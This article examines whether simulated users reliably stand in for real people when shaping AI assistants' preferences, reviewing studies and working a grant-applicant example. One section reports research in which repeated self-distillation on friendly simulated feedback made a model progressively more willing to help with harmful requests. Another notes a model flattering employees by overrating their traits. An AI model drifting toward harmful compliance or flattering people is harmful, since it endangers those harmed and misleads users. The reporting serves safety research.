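People with unusual views are also less likely to find them in a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised Americans' opinions on public questions. A model trained on people's ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion. On a question about tariffs, with 1,000 opinions to summarise, the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about AI, the gap was about 0.02. These differences are modest, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with people. But chance doesn't explain the differences, because the gap for a randomly chosen group of opinions was just 0.001–0.002.

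Many of the people who saw themselves as a minority wrote hesitantly, with phrases like "I'm not sure", which may have made their opinions easier to overlook. A summary of applicants' wishes could leave out those of undecided applicants for the same reason.

Condensing conversations can also turn doubt into certainty. According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents that worked from a model's summaries gave answers more often but got fewer of them right. Among 15 failures the researchers examined, one recurring fault was that the model had summarized something ambiguous as fact. In the same way, a note that a simulated user "seemed to like the gentler version, though it was hard to tell" can easily become "prefers gentle comments" in the prompt.

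A condensed prompt can just as easily leave out how strong people's preferences are. Suppose 60 applicants would rate gentle comments 1 point higher than blunt ones, while 40 would rate blunt comments 5 points higher. "Most applicants prefer gentle comments" is true, but giving everyone gentle comments instead of blunt ones would gain 60 points and lose 200. Whether one person's points can be weighed against another's is debatable, but a developer who sees only that sentence wouldn't know to consider the question.

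### Do gains with simulated users carry over to people?

An assistant can improve greatly with simulated users without improving at all with real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with four different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. Three were a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. The fourth was the same model further trained, much like UserLM, on what real people had typed to ChatGPT. Other models scored each simulated conversation, and the assistant learned from the scores.

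The researchers then tested the assistants on 1,024 real conversations, using a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. They also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side. Each person chose the reply they preferred at every turn, for at least five turns.

| Simulated user in training | Gain with that simulated user (points out of 100) | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
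|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 23.5 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-play with a persona | 20.7 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 21.6 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items. All four assistants improved by a similar amount when judged only by conversations with their own simulated users. With people, the assistant trained on plain role-play was no better than the assistant the researchers started with. The one trained with the more realistic user beat it in 57.3% of comparisons.

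Assistants trained with larger role-playing user models showed no clear gain, whereas a larger version of the user model trained on real messages raised the checklist score to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user.

This experiment changed the assistant's weights rather than producing a written prompt, and the assistant was far smaller than current ones. People also judged each reply on the spot, so their choices are first answers rather than considered ones. Still, a prompt distilled from role-played conversations draws on the same unrealistic behaviour, so a high score with the simulated users from those conversations would be poor evidence that it helps real people.

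Written profiles have had similar problems. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that reads papers a scientist has chosen and writes a profile of their interests. It did very well with simulated scientists, and a judge model found 97.1% of the statements in the profiles consistent with the papers they cited. When 21 real researchers used it, they were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and report content. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. One was a claim about the person in general that applied only to some of their papers, so the profile had again lost the condition under which the claim held. Even when told about each kind of error, language models predicted which outputs people would dislike no better than always giving the more common answer would.

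*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* by Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) reports a more encouraging result. An assistant learned from 1,000 simulated people what users tend to care about, such as when it interrupts and how much it does without asking. It then adjusted to each of 34 real participants using their feedback, and they preferred its replies more often than those of the versions it was compared with. This approach seems sensible because it uses simulation to decide what to find out and gets the answers from the real person. But the result doesn't show that the simulated answers would have been good enough alone.

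### When the loop keeps running

The loop may also run for many rounds. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) shows that repeated rounds can go badly wrong even when the feedback looks harmless. Self-distillation here means training a model to respond without some extra text as it would with that text. Unlike a distilled prompt, this training changes the model's weights.

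The researchers started with Qwen3 14B, an open model, and 20 harmful requests that it either refused or answered safely. A smaller model played a friendly user who commented on each response. The researchers told it to accept refusals and never press for compliance, and early on it praised Qwen for being clear and firm. They then trained Qwen to respond as though it had seen this feedback, and used the updated model for the next round.

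Over the rounds, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests, including ones it hadn't seen in training. On one safety test, the share of requests it complied with rose from 31% to 55%. It reached 64% in a variant where the simulated user added general advice to the request instead of commenting on the response. The researchers reported the stage of training at which the model was least safe, so 55% and 64% are peak figures. They got similar results when they replaced the simulated user with a fixed remark such as "I like owls", but not when the remark was "Do not help with my request". Training on randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the problem, although training on some specially selected ones did.

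Nobody reading the simulated user's comments would have guessed the outcome, because the comments approved of the refusals. The experiment shows that friendly feedback doesn't guarantee a good result after many rounds, and that someone has to check the assistant's behaviour along the way. It doesn't show that rewriting a prompt has the same effect.

### Letting people correct the summary

The main advantage of a distilled prompt over learned weights is that people can read and edit it. An applicant who sees "prefers gentle comments" could change it to "prefers gentle comments on the writing and blunt ones on the budget".

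Meta already uses something like this on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system that infers people's interests from their activity, lists some of them in plain words, and lets people add or remove entries. A person's edit overrides later inferences until the person changes it. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 entries, they rated about 88.5% accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% were things they had viewed without being interested and 29% were passing interests. In most of the rejections, the system seems to have had evidence of what people did but misjudged what they wanted.

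Corrections can also improve predictions. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), about 900 people each made 20 choices, either between actions in a moral dilemma or between films. After each choice, some saw what the system had inferred about their preferences, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inferred preference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

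| | Change in accuracy from keeping or removing | Change in accuracy from adjusting strength |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (could be chance) | +2.6 points |

People who could only keep or remove statements about films still clearly preferred the summary that used their edits, though it predicted their choices no better. As with choice blindness, people's approval of a description doesn't prove it is right. The method also makes the difference between prompts and learned weights smaller, because it translates part of what a model has learned into sentences people can edit.

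Most preference elicitation gives people no chance to reconsider, but reviewing a summary can come close to providing one. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), a model rated how 20 employees communicate, based on 90 days of their messages and meetings. The employees also rated themselves, then compared the two sets of ratings alongside quotations from their conversations. In 411 reviews, they agreed with the model 141 times, rejected its rating 142 times, settled on a compromise 42 times and adopted its rating 31 times. The remaining reviews had no clear outcome.

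Some of those 31 changes were probably real discoveries, since the quotations reminded people of things they had forgotten. In other cases, people may have deferred to the model. It tended to overrate desirable traits, and rated people's preciseness 1.69 points higher on a five-point scale than they rated it themselves. An applicant might likewise accept "handles criticism well" because it is flattering.

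People may also want to remove a line that is true. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports that people were uncomfortable with 22 inferences about themselves they considered inaccurate, and with 15 accurate ones they didn't want brought up. An applicant may not want an assistant to keep a note that criticism makes them nervous, even if it predicts their reactions well.

In all these studies, people reviewed a description based on their own behaviour. A prompt distilled from simulated users doesn't describe any particular person, and an assistant's instructions are usually hidden from the person using it. Applicants therefore can't correct a written prompt until a developer shows them the relevant line. Even then, they can notice a wrong line more easily than a missing one. An applicant who reads "prefers gentle comments" may agree without remembering that they want their budget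 criticised harshly, so the assistant would do better to ask when the rule should not apply.

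## How can one test whether a simulated preference is good enough to use?

A direct test needs three answers for each person: their first answer, their reconsidered answer, and the answer a simulation gave in their place. Researchers don't yet seem to have collected all three. The closest attempt uses a Korean panel that met in 2017 to discuss whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed the panel before it had any information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records and took them through similar stages with six models.

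| Share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side | Real panel | Simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After the arguments | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

Only one model started close to the real panel, and all six ended with a majority against the reactors. Each simulated citizen's record held just five facts, so richer records might have produced better results. The organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the simulated citizens who changed their minds matched the real people who did.

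### A test with real applicants

For the grant applicants, a full test could go like this:

1. Recruit people who are using the assistant on a draft of their own. Set some of them aside for tuning the simulation, and leave them out of the final score.
2. Collect first answers with two wordings ("honest" and "harsh") and two methods (choosing between finished sets of comments, and rating each set alone). Vary the order, and count each person's first choice as their first answer.
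3. Two to four weeks later, ask some of the same questions again without mentioning any conflict.
4. Show people pairs of their own answers and let them keep both, change one or swap them. Include placebo pairs, in which the two answers already agree.
5. Simulate the same people from their profiles and earlier conversations, without giving the model any of their answers from the study.
6. Score the simulation against both first and reconsidered answers.

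Step 3 measures how often people change their answers for no particular reason. Without it, a researcher would mistake ordinary inconsistency for reflection. Step 4 includes placebo pairs, which made up about half of the pairs that Benjamin and colleagues showed their students. The placebos made it harder for the students to guess that the researchers wanted changes. They also give people with no conflicts a chance to revise. To keep the challenge balanced, everyone should see arguments for both kinds of comments. People who stand by two conflicting answers have no single reconsidered answer, so they need their own category.

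Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Jang and colleagues told simulated citizens what their real counterparts had first answered. This moved the final results closer to the real panel's, but mostly because the simulated citizens took the side they were given. The model may also have seen the questions during training. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 comparisons between people and models tested the models on new scenarios. Applicants' unpublished drafts would largely avoid this problem.

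A developer who also puts the simulated applicants through step 4 would need placebos for them too. In another of Jang and colleagues' experiments, simply asking simulated citizens the same question again changed 5–30% of their answers, depending on the model. When an opposing argument appeared as something they had said earlier, 81–93% switched sides.

Some of the human data needed for this test already exists. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans repeated 17 experimental tasks, most of them classic tests of bias. The dataset includes people's repeated answers to the same questions, but not the answers they would give after being asked to reconsider.

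### One hundred applicants

Suppose 100 applicants choose between gentle and blunt comments. After reconsidering, 80 keep their first answer and 20 change it. The simulation matches the first answers of 60 of the 80 who kept theirs and 10 of the 20 who changed.

With only two options, the simulation must match the reconsidered answers of the other 10 changers.

| | 80 keepers | 20 changers | All 100 |
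|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation matches first answer | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Simulation matches reconsidered answer | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First answer matches reconsidered answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The simulation scores 70, but a developer who asked each applicant one question and believed the answer would score 80. That direct question is the baseline to beat, because asking it usually takes little effort and an assistant is already talking to the person. A simulation scores higher only if it gets more changers right than it gets keepers wrong. Here it gets 10 changers right and 20 keepers wrong. Even a simulation that predicted every change would have to be right about more than 60 of the 80 keepers to score higher than the direct question.

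The total of 70 also doesn't show whether the simulation anticipates reflection. This one is right about half the changers, as a coin flip would be, so there is no sign that it does. Another simulation might match the first answers of 50 keepers and no changers. It would look useless when tested against first answers, matching only 50 out of 100, but it would also match 70 reconsidered answers, including those of all 20 changers.

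This second simulation would be a poor replacement for asking people, but it would be useful for choosing whom to ask again. Suppose the assistant asks everyone, then invites people to reconsider whenever the simulation disagrees with them. With the second simulation, it would invite 50 people, including all 20 changers, and end up with 100 correct answers. With the original simulation, it would invite 30 people, including 10 changers, and end up with 90. Inviting 30 people at random would reach about 6 changers and give about 86. This difference is visible only when keepers and changers are scored separately.

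#### How sure can 100 people make us?

The 95% confidence interval for the simulation's score runs from about 61% to 79%. For the changers alone, it runs from about 30% to 70%, so the simulation could be much better or much worse than a coin flip for that group.

The comparison with the direct question depends on the 30 people for whom exactly one method was right. The direct question won 20 of these cases and the simulation won 10. The difference is 10 points, with a standard error of

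√(20 + 10 − (20 − 10)²/100) ≈ 5.4 points

The interval therefore runs from about −1 to 21 points. A developer can't conclude that asking is better, and has even less reason to conclude that the two are equally good. To claim equality, the developer would have to choose an acceptable gap beforehand, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero.

With 400 people and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 5–15 points. To estimate the success rate for changers to within 10 points, a developer would need about 96 changers, or 480 people if one in five changes their answer. At Cornell, 237 of the 275 students invited back returned, so a developer might recruit 580 people to finish with 500. The Cornell students were paid $40.25 per visit for sessions of up to two hours. At that rate the study would cost around $43,000, though a few questions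 about comments should take much less time.

Some of the 20 people who changed may also have done so at random. If 8 of them did, even a perfect simulation of people's reasoning would match only about 16 of the 20.

### What developers check now

Existing checks are much narrower. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent. Simulated users supplied the corrections in the main experiments, so the paper separately tests the simulation procedure on the records of five AI researchers. The test covered 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher hadn't.

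The simulation intervened at 95.3% of the moments when a real correction occurred and did not intervene at 94.0% of the other moments. It was less accurate about the content of the corrections, identifying the preference behind them only 66.8% of the time.

This test compares the simulation with people on held-out records, and most simulated users are never tested this way. But nearly half of the test moments were corrections. If people correct an agent at only one moment in 20, then out of 1,000 moments the simulation would correct the agent at about 48 moments when people did and 57 when they did not, so more than half of its corrections would be false alarms. The exact share depends on how typical the test's moments without corrections were.

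The check also counts silence as satisfaction, although a researcher may have been too busy to object. It doesn't measure whether the researchers would stand by their corrections later. The simulated users in the main experiments had three other profiles, so the check supports the procedure but not those particular preferences.

Maiorano (2026), in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, proposes a check for teams that don't have users yet. A model plays someone using a new interface and reports a problem. The team sorts the simulated problems into categories, such as errors or navigation, and compares them with public app reviews, support messages and software bug reports. The main measure of overlap is

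W = sum of the smaller values / sum of the larger values

where each category contributes one smaller and one larger value. If 90% of simulated complaints concern navigation and 10% concern errors, while real complaints split the other way, W is (0.1 + 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.11. Identical patterns score 1.

The best method scored 0.128 on reviews of the ride-hailing app Gojek and 0.087 on reviews of Tinder. Both scores fell to zero when Maiorano repeatedly resampled the reviews. A cruder measure, which compares only the most common categories, reached a perfect score once it included the top ten, but this was almost guaranteed because there are only ten categories.

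The low scores are useful because they showed that the simulation complained almost entirely about navigation. A high score would have been harder to interpret, since the reviews are about other products and come from people annoyed enough to write them. Maiorano says the protocol doesn't establish what individuals would do or what users prefer.

### Warning signs that need no new data

Before recruiting anyone, a developer can check whether the simulated answers depend on things that shouldn't matter: the order of the options, the wording of the persona and the model playing the user. When there are two options, a simulated answer that flips with their order can be right in only one of the two orders. If the answers flip for 30 of 100 simulated users, accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 85%, even if the other 70 are all right.

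Order doesn't always matter much. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes a test in which simulated people answered the same personality questionnaire with the statements in five different orders. Of 9,000 scores, 61% didn't change. The choice of model can matter far more, as the 29–89% range on the reactors shows. Developers should run all three checks on their own question.

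### Matching the evidence to the use

#### Generating hypotheses

Developers need the least evidence that simulated users match real ones when they use the simulation only to suggest what to study next. If simulated applicants complain that blunt comments don't make clear what to fix first, a developer can ask real applicants whether they agree.

Simulations are less useful for deciding which ideas deserve a study. Hullman and colleagues report that models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from a set of published experiments, but also found effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good and a model has both rates. It would approve about 8 good ideas and 75 bad ones, so about 10% of the approved ideas would be good, the same share as in the original list. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would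 make the models look worse than they are.

A simulation can also match people's most common choice but miss less common ones. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 people in 12 commercial studies of where users first click on a screen. The model's most common choice matched people's in 71% of tasks, but its clicks covered an average of 5.4 places per task, compared with 9.0 for people. It often failed to reproduce the mistakes that such studies are meant to find. Neither detailed personas nor the newer GPT-5.2 solved this.

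Near-unanimous simulated users are therefore a warning sign. A developer should ask real people before dropping an idea because no simulated user raised it.

#### Ranking product versions

To rank two versions of an assistant by simulation, a developer needs a record of earlier comparisons in which the simulation made its prediction before the human result came in. Companies usually get the human result from an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users. *SimGym* (2026) reports that simulated shoppers can reliably predict the results of such tests. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska and Mansour, 2026) more cautiously proposes using simulation to screen designs and calls live experiments the gold standard.

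*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) shows why a simulation's record should be compared with a baseline. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of 67 past marketing tests, but it tended to predict improvements, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. Many of the effects were so small that repeating a real test would give the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% isn't clear evidence of skill. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects.

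A developer should distrust a ranking that reverses with a different model or persona wording, or simulated differences far larger than any seen with real users. If two versions are close, or one is more flattering, real users should decide between them. Clicks aren't enough when one version is more flattering, because an A/B test records what people do at the time. Even a simulation that predicted every A/B test perfectly would only have been shown to match something like people's first answers, rather than what they would say on reflection.

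#### Setting a default for a group

A default for a whole group needs a sample of real people from that group. The sample can also correct the simulation. Suppose 400 applicants go through the reconsideration stage and 55% end up preferring blunt comments. The simulation says 40% for the same 400 people and 43% for 10,000 other applicants. A simple corrected estimate for the wider group is

55% + (43% − 40%) = 58%

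The simulation's 15-point error cancels out as long as the 400 people are a random sample of the wider group. The result estimates reconsidered answers because the 400 people gave reconsidered answers. If they had given first answers, the same method would estimate those instead.

The gain in precision is small so far. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. At that rate, the simulation would add the equivalent of at most about 50 people to the 400.

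*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends using simulated estimates only after they pass an equivalence test like the one described for the 100 applicants. The developer should repeat that test for each group that might get its own default, such as first-time applicants. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which simulated labels were 90% accurate, yet 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than another. If error rates differ between groups, or the majority is narrow, the developer should ask more people or make users choose for themselves.

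#### Acting for one person

The test is strictest here because the simulation has to be more accurate about individuals than asking them directly, with keepers and changers scored separately. The simulation in the example fails because it is wrong about 30 people, compared with 20 for asking directly.

Asking still interrupts people. In the example, asking prevents 10 mistakes per 100 people, so it is worthwhile if a mistake is more than ten times as bad for a person as having to answer the question. A wrong guess about whether to cut a section of the application is probably that bad, but a wrong guess about comma style may not be.

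An accurate preference also has to affect what the assistant does. Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents written rules based on one user's past corrections, which raised how often the agents followed the relevant preferences from 31.6% to only 55.0%. A developer should therefore check the assistant's comments as well as its instructions.

The assistant should check whether the simulated answer changes with the order of the options or the wording of the persona, or conflicts with something the applicant has said. A quick question may not be enough before it submits the application, because the applicant might change their first answer on reflection. The assistant should show them the conflict and the consequences, and wait for their decision.
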